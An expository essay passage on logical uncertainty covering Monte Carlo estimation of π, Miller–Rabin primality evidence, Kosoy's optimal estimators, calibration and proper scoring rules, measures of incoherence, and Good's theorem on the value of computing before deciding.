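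An assistant picks random points in a circle and tells a statistician how many fall in a certain region, without saying what the region is. The region is a square with its corners on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the square has an area of 2, so a point falls inside it with probability 2/π, or about 0.637. The assistant can check a point from its coordinates, without using any digits of π. The statistician treats the frequency as an unknown number θ, like the bias of a coin, so she can start with a prior over θ and condition on the reports without breaking any axiom of probability. With enough points, she gives a probability above 0.999 to the claim that the sixth decimal of 2/θ is 2. The assistant then reveals that 2/θ is π, whose sixth decimal is 2.

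The experiment is very inefficient. After n points, the uncertainty in π is about 2.4/√n, so determining the sixth decimal with this much confidence takes at least 400 trillion points. Calculating the digit by hand would take far less time.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane themselves object to the method for a more basic reason, which is that a prior for the disguised quantity may not express the statistician's doubt about π. Suppose her prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Then 2/θ lies between 3 and 4 only if θ lies between 1/2 and 2/3, which has a probability of 1/6. She would never give such a low probability to the claim that π is between 3 and 4 if she knew what she was estimating. Enough data would eventually swamp the prior, but after ten points her probabilities would describe an imaginary coin rather than her opinion of π. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019),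 they connect the method with a failure of Total Evidence, the principle that one should use everything one knows, and propose measuring how incoherent a person is instead.

An experiment can also provide evidence about a claim without hiding the claim from the person running it. A standard test for primes picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, but Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases. Someone who has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors of her number near 10^100 starts with a probability of 0.0190 that it is prime, or odds of about 1 to 52. Each pass multiplies the odds by at least 4, so ten passes with independently chosen bases bring the probability above 0.9999.

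The bases for the Miller–Rabin test must be chosen at random. In 1995, François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime base below 307. Someone who always tested the same few small prime bases and treated each pass as independent evidence would be almost certain that this number was prime.

Even when an experiment gives the right answer, it doesn't show why the answer is right. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling a circuit's outputs works just as well after its design is scrambled beyond recognition. Using a fixed list of random-looking inputs instead of random ones makes no difference, so they don't think randomness separates sampling from proof. They hope independence arguments can supply reasons as proofs do, but have no formal account of the difference.

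### The best estimate in polynomial time

Kosoy judges an estimate by comparing it with what other efficient programs could achieve. She starts with a whole class of questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions that may come up. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. In the simplest version, a program P whose running time is at most a polynomial in k is an optimal estimator if, for every other such program Q,

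E[(P(x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − t(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k. The margin ε(k) may depend on Q but must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², and every other such power.

Kosoy proves under some technical conditions that optimal estimators are calibrated. To see why, suppose P outputs 0.7 for a tenth of the questions, but the answer is yes for only 60% of these. Let Q be the same program, except that it outputs 0.6 whenever P outputs 0.7. Q is just as fast, and its average squared error is lower by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.001. If this difference persisted as k grew, P would not be optimal.

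An optimal estimator can provide no information about the answer. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For certain yes-or-no questions about such a function's input, someone who sees only the output can do no better than chance in polynomial time, even if the output determines the answer. The constant 1/2 is then an optimal estimator for these questions.

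The best estimate depends on how much computing time is allowed. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002 that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a number is prime. By Kosoy's definition, the optimal estimate of the probability that the number on the plate is prime is therefore 0, and 22% is right only for someone restricted to mental arithmetic.

The definition also concerns averages over large questions, so an optimal estimator may be badly wrong about any finite number of them, or about questions an opponent selects. It doesn't cover a lone conjecture either. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* points out that the best output for a single question is its truth value. If one program always prints 1 and another always prints 0, one of them is already perfect for Goldbach's conjecture, but we don't know which. To get a probability strictly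 between 0 and 1, one has to place the claim in a class, and most claims belong to several. For example, 10^100 + 1 is an odd number near 10^100, which suggests a probability of 0.0087 that it is prime. But it also has the form 10^k + 1, and such numbers are never prime unless k is a power of 2, so it is composite.

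## Judging the probabilities and deciding whether to compute further

The best credence in a single mathematical claim is its truth value, so we can judge a method for assigning credences only by how well it does on a series of claims that somebody later settles.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated over such a series if, for each credence x she uses, a proportion x of the claims she gave that credence are true. Five numbers from 1001 to 1013 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. One forecaster gives each of them a probability of 0.4 of being prime. Another spends a minute trying to divide them by 7, finds that 1001 is 7 × 143, and gives 1001 a probability of 0 and each of the others 0.5.

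| Number | Factors | First forecaster | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 7 × 143 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1003 | 17 × 59 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1007 | 19 × 53 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1009 | prime | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1013 | prime | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | | 1.00 |

Two of the five numbers are prime, so the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second is too, because half of the numbers she gave 0.5 are prime and the one she gave 0 is not. Her extra minute of work improves only her squared error.

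A scoring rule sets a penalty for each combination of credence and truth value. With a strictly proper rule, such as squared error, only an honest report minimises the expected penalty. If a forecaster gives the same credence x to a group of claims, and a proportion f of them are true, her average squared error is

(x − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term measures how badly calibrated she is. The second term shrinks as she separates the true claims from the false ones, as the second forecaster began to do by treating 1001 differently.

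Rewarding calibration alone would encourage people to misreport. Suppose a forecaster has given 0.5 to three claims, two of which were true, and she knows the next claim is false. If she gives it 0.5 as well, her record will be perfectly calibrated. Under squared error, she would receive a penalty of 0.25 for that answer and none for an honest 0.

Squared error also has a practical meaning. Suppose someone offers the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a claim is true, at a random price between 0 and 1 dollar, and she buys it if the price is below her credence x. If the claim is false, she buys with probability x and pays x/2 on average when she does, so her expected loss is x²/2. If it is true, she forgoes a profit whenever the price is above x, so her expected loss is (1 − x)²/2. Either way, she loses half her squared error on average. Levinstein describes the general method of valuing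 a credence by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead to. Under some natural assumptions, this produces the kind of measure that philosophers who study accuracy already accept.

Proper scoring rules can differ in how heavily they penalize a mistake. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the credence the forecaster gave to the truth, so being certain of a falsehood incurs an infinite penalty. Presuming independence gave probability 1 to the false claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The penalty for that mistake is 1 under squared error, but under the logarithmic score no later success could make up for it.

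### From easy claims to hard ones

A number between 32 and 1,368 is prime if none of the eleven primes up to 31 divides it. A forecaster who tries those primes and then answers 0 or 1 will have a perfect score on such numbers. But if she uses the same method near 10^100, only about 2.8% of the numbers that pass her checks will be prime. Her average squared error on those numbers will be about 0.97, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 0.5 every time. Her score on small numbers, where she can finish the calculation, is therefore no guide to how well she guesses when she can't.

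The claims available for scoring are also a biased sample. People have settled them, so on average they are easier than the claims that are still open.

Scoring a program by its worst case doesn't remove the need to choose a sample of questions. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* points out that a program that can't solve a problem exactly gets its best worst-case score by always answering 1/2, because any other answer risks a larger error on some question. The paper therefore recommends averaging over the questions that come up in practice. The result then depends on which questions those are, so a forecaster who does well on textbook exercises may do badly on research problems.

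One partial remedy is to make the forecaster answer before she has time to finish the calculation, and settle the claim afterwards. For example, she might have one minute, without a computer, to say how likely a fifty-digit number is to be prime. She has to guess, but a computer can check the number almost at once. This tests her guesses about claims that are hard for her but not for everyone. A mathematical argument can suggest the right frequency for a few series of claims that nobody can settle, such as those about first digits in the Benford test, but most open conjectures have no such argument.

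### Measuring incoherence

We can score credences only after the claims are settled, but we can check earlier whether the credences are coherent. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of three sentences is true and gives each a credence of 0.5. For each sentence, she will pay $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if the sentence is true. She therefore spends $1.50 on the three tickets and gets back $1 whichever sentence is true. Seidenfeld and colleagues propose conceding that people who are uncertain about logic or mathematics are incoherent, and measuring how incoherent they are.

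Her guaranteed loss depends on how many tickets she buys, rising from 50 cents with one ticket on each sentence to 5 dollars with ten. To measure her incoherence regardless of the number of tickets, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. One way to measure that size is to add up the most she could lose on each bet, a total they call her escrow. Her rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to escrow that an opponent can achieve. Here it is 0.50/1.50 = 1/3. More generally, if exactly one of a set of sentences is true and her credences in them add up to q, where q is above 1, the rate is (q − 1)/q. For ten candidate digits with a credence of 6/7 each, which Demski's approximation may give at first, the rate is about 0.88.

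One reason to use a rate of incoherence is that coherence is all or nothing. Rounding coherent probabilities to two decimal places can make them incoherent, and so can rounding to ten, but Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that the two results are equally defective. The rate can also guide someone who is already incoherent and has to set another betting price.

Suppose the person with three credences of 0.5 has to assign a credence to "the first or the second sentence is true". Adding her credences in the first two sentences gives 1, and subtracting her credence in the third from 1 gives 0.5. The axioms support both calculations and give her no reason to prefer either. According to a theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, any credence from 0.5 to 1 leaves her rate at 1/3. A credence of 0.4 would raise it. An opponent could sell her tickets on the first two sentences for 50 cents each and buy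 from her, for 40 cents, a ticket on the claim that one of them is true. The payments on the tickets would cancel out, and she would lose 60 cents on an escrow of 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.60 dollars, a rate of 0.375.

The theorem covers any bet whose payment depends on which of the sentences is true. Let the smallest payment be a and the largest b, and let μ be the sum of the payments, each multiplied by her credence in the corresponding sentence. If q is above 1, she can choose any price between a and b that satisfies

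μ − (q − 1)b ≤ price ≤ μ − (q − 1)a

without raising her rate. If q is exactly 1, the only safe price is μ, the usual expected value.

In the experiment with points in a circle, an assistant had to hide from the statistician that the unknown frequency was 2/π. Suppose the statistician knows this. Spreading her credence over several values is then incoherent, because 2/π is a constant, but she can still apply Bayes' rule to the reports. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if she does, her credences will almost surely converge to the right value and her incoherence will tend to 0.

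Measures of incoherence can differ even for a single sentence whose truth value is fixed by logic. Peirce's law is a logical truth, so someone who sells a 1-dollar ticket on it for 60 cents is sure to lose 40 cents. One measure divides this sure loss by the most she can lose, which is also 40 cents, so her rate of incoherence is 1. The rate would still be 1 if she charged 99 cents. Dividing by the 1-dollar stake instead gives rates of 0.40 and 0.01, which better reflect how far each price is from the ticket's true value. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several measures based on Dutch books with others based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and favours one of each kind.

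Seidenfeld and colleagues also give reasons for not weakening the axioms instead. A weaker set of rules, such as Gaifman's, may not match what a particular person can work out. They add that none of these proposals includes a theory of how the person should make decisions. They also ask what still distinguishes coherent from incoherent credences if the reasoner determines which worlds count, as on Hacking's view.

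Someone who accepts impossible worlds can reply that the difference remains but depends on what the reasoner has ruled out. The person with three credences of 0.5 is incoherent on Hacking's view too, because she knows that exactly one of the sentences is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a remote digit of π is even becomes incoherent only once she rules out one of the answers. Measured against the stake, her rate of incoherence is 0.4 if the digit is even and 0.6 if it is odd, so she can't find out her rate without computing the digit.

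That rate is also just the distance between her credence and the truth, which is not a proper measure. So it can't replace a scoring rule, though its inventors don't propose it as one.

### Paying for a computation

The complaint about decisions has an answer in a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone with coherent credences has to choose one of several acts, and can first make an observation that costs nothing and has possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a by her present credences, and EU(a | Eₖ) its expected utility once she has conditioned on Eₖ. Then

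the sum over k of P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

On the right, she chooses one act for every case, while on the left she can choose a different act for each result. She can still choose the same act every time, so she can't expect to do worse on the left, and she expects to do better if some possible result would change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar results to an unpublished note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

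A computation is worth paying for if it raises the expected result of a decision by more than it costs. Suppose a ticket costs 6 dollars and pays 10 dollars if a certain digit of π is even, and someone's credence that it is even is 0.5. If she buys the ticket without computing the digit, her expected result is 5 − 6 = −1 dollar, so she should decline. If she computes the digit first, there is a 50% chance that she will find it is even, buy the ticket, and gain 4 dollars. Otherwise she will decline and lose nothing. Computing the digit raises her expected result from 0 to 2 dollars, so it is worth up to 2 dollars.

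| Credence that the digit is even | Expected gain without computing | Expected gain after computing | Value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (decline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 (decline) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0 (either) | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 (buy) | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.00 (buy) | 4.00 | 0 |

The computation is worth most when she is undecided about the ticket, and nothing when she is already certain. Pettigrew applies Good's theorem to personally possible worlds, following a suggestion of Hacking's. Here these include some worlds where the digit is even and some where it is odd.

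The same method covers computations that may fail. Suppose she uses the calculator from an earlier section, and trusts it enough to raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.95 if it displays "even" and lower it to 0.05 if it displays "odd". With probability 1/2 she will buy the ticket and expect to gain 9.50 − 6 = 3.50 dollars, so using the calculator is worth 1.75 dollars. If she instead has a reliable program with a 10% chance of finishing in time, and not finishing is no evidence about the digit, running it is worth a tenth of 2 dollars, or 20 cents. Sometimes a calculation shifts her credences without making her certain of any particular result, for example because she can't quite read her notes. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves a version of Good's theorem for such cases, in which people update by Jeffrey's rule.

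Computing can be worthwhile even if nobody is offering a bet. A reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in a claim about a digit has an expected squared error of 0.25, which learning the digit would reduce to 0. Pettigrew gives a version of the theorem for accuracy, but adds that the reasoner needs an exchange rate between accuracy and other goods to decide how much to give up for accuracy. A claim that other people will build on may deserve more checking than its credence suggests. If a hundred independent lemmas each have a credence of 0.99, the credence that all of them are true is only about 0.37.

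### When to run a parser

A bettor can also pay to have a string parsed before she decides whether to bet on it. Take the string s from earlier, which is well-formed with probability 0.8 and, if well-formed, true with probability 0.75. A strict ticket, which pays only if s is a true sentence, costs 7 dollars and pays 10. Without parsing, the ticket is worth 6 dollars, so she should decline it. If she parses s first, the parser accepts it with probability 0.8. The ticket is then worth 7.50 dollars, and she gains 50 cents on average by buying it. Parsing is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 dollars.

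A called-off ticket at the same price would refund her 7 dollars if s were ill-formed, so parsing s first is worth nothing. She should buy the ticket whether or not she parses s, and she expects to gain 40 cents either way.

For an ordinary grammar, parsing takes almost no computation and is nearly always worthwhile for a strict bet. This changes if well-formedness depends on a proof, as it does for strings about the Goldbach term. Someone betting on one of those has to decide in advance how long to search for an exception and estimate the chance of finding one in that time.

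### Whether the theory excuses laziness

Even if people may be uncertain of logical truths they haven't worked out, Pettigrew argues that someone who never thinks can be criticised if she should have expected the benefit of thinking to outweigh the effort. Almost anyone who knows some logic should be certain of (¬(A ∨ B) → ¬A), because it takes only a moment to check. A logic teacher who has derived De Morgan's laws a hundred times has no excuse for doubting them, but a first-year student may have one, since deriving them would take her much more effort. Pettigrew counts it as an advantage that he doesn't need to draw a line between obvious and subtle logical truths.

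Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's view doesn't describe what ordinary people can infer with limited resources. Pettigrew regards describing this as a separate task. His theory covers when to look for a logical truth and how to revise one's credences after finding it, but he leaves it to others to explain how people find one.

The answer is weaker for someone who has hardly any opinions. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each of two sentences, A and B, and has never considered whether they could both be true. Her credences allow any probability from 0 to 0.5 that both are true. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 2 dollars and pays 10 if both are true. If that probability is 0.2, finding out whether they are before she decides is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.60 dollars, but if it is 0, finding out is worth nothing. Pettigrew holds that she must do the reasoning only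 if it is worth the cost on every weighting of the worlds that fits her credences. Because the reasoning is worthless on one of these weightings, she has no obligation to pay even a cent for it and can't be criticized for not doing it, even though her lack of opinions may be due to laziness.

Her position resembles that of people with imprecise credences, who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such people under the plausible theories of how they should decide. For them, whether free information is always worth having depends on the decision theory.

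The criticism also depends on what the lazy person believes and wants. If she is wrongly certain that a proof is correct, she expects to gain nothing by checking it. If she cares little about accuracy and none of her decisions depend on the proof, she has no reason to check it either. Many people would still call her careless, but Pettigrew can call her irrational only if her beliefs and aims gave her a reason to think harder.

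### A reasoner for whom thinking is free

Pettigrew uses the same principle to explain why a reasoner with no limits on computing, processing or storage should be logically omniscient. Such a reasoner can work out any logical truth immediately and without using up resources, so by Good's theorem it must acquire all the logical knowledge that might improve its decisions or its accuracy. But it still has to spend resources to get evidence about the world, by building a telescope or waiting for the result of an experiment, so it may rationally remain ignorant of many empirical facts. This supports Smithies' thesis that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters, at least for ideal reasoners.

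On this account, the asymmetry comes from assuming that computation is free and observation is not, rather than from anything special about logic. If observation were free as well, the same theorem would require empirical omniscience. Free computation also has to mean more than having a very fast computer, because learning that a sentence of arithmetic has no proof may require finishing an infinite search, which no program can do.

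### The cost of deciding whether to think

Working out that a computation is worth 2 dollars is itself a computation. Suppose the person with the 6-dollar ticket doesn't know whether computing the digit would cost 1 dollar or 4, and considers the two equally likely. The average cost is 2.50 dollars, so she should not compute the digit on her present information. But if she first estimated the cost, there would be a 50% chance that she would find it was 1 dollar, compute the digit, and expect to gain 2 − 1 = 1 dollar. The estimate is therefore worth up to 50 cents. She could also spend money investigating whether the estimate would cost less than that, but at some point she has to act on an estimate she hasn't checked.

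Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox. It clearly leads to a regress if a person has to apply the theory to each of her decisions before she makes it. The regress doesn't arise if the theory is only a standard by which someone else can judge her, but then it doesn't help her decide when to stop thinking. An observer can say that she ought to have computed the digit, given her credences and the time and effort required, even if she never weighed them herself.

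*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* leaves the regress out of its model because including it would add a great deal of complexity. The model fixes a limit on computing and counts the best method within that limit as the rational choice, even if nobody yet knows how to find that method. Someone with exactly an hour can use this standard without asking whether to take longer, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

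In practice, people rely on habits, such as parsing a string before betting on it or abandoning a proof search after an hour. They can compare habits over many claims by weighing each habit's gains against the computing it requires. A habit that does well on claims people can settle may still waste time or stop too soon on harder ones.
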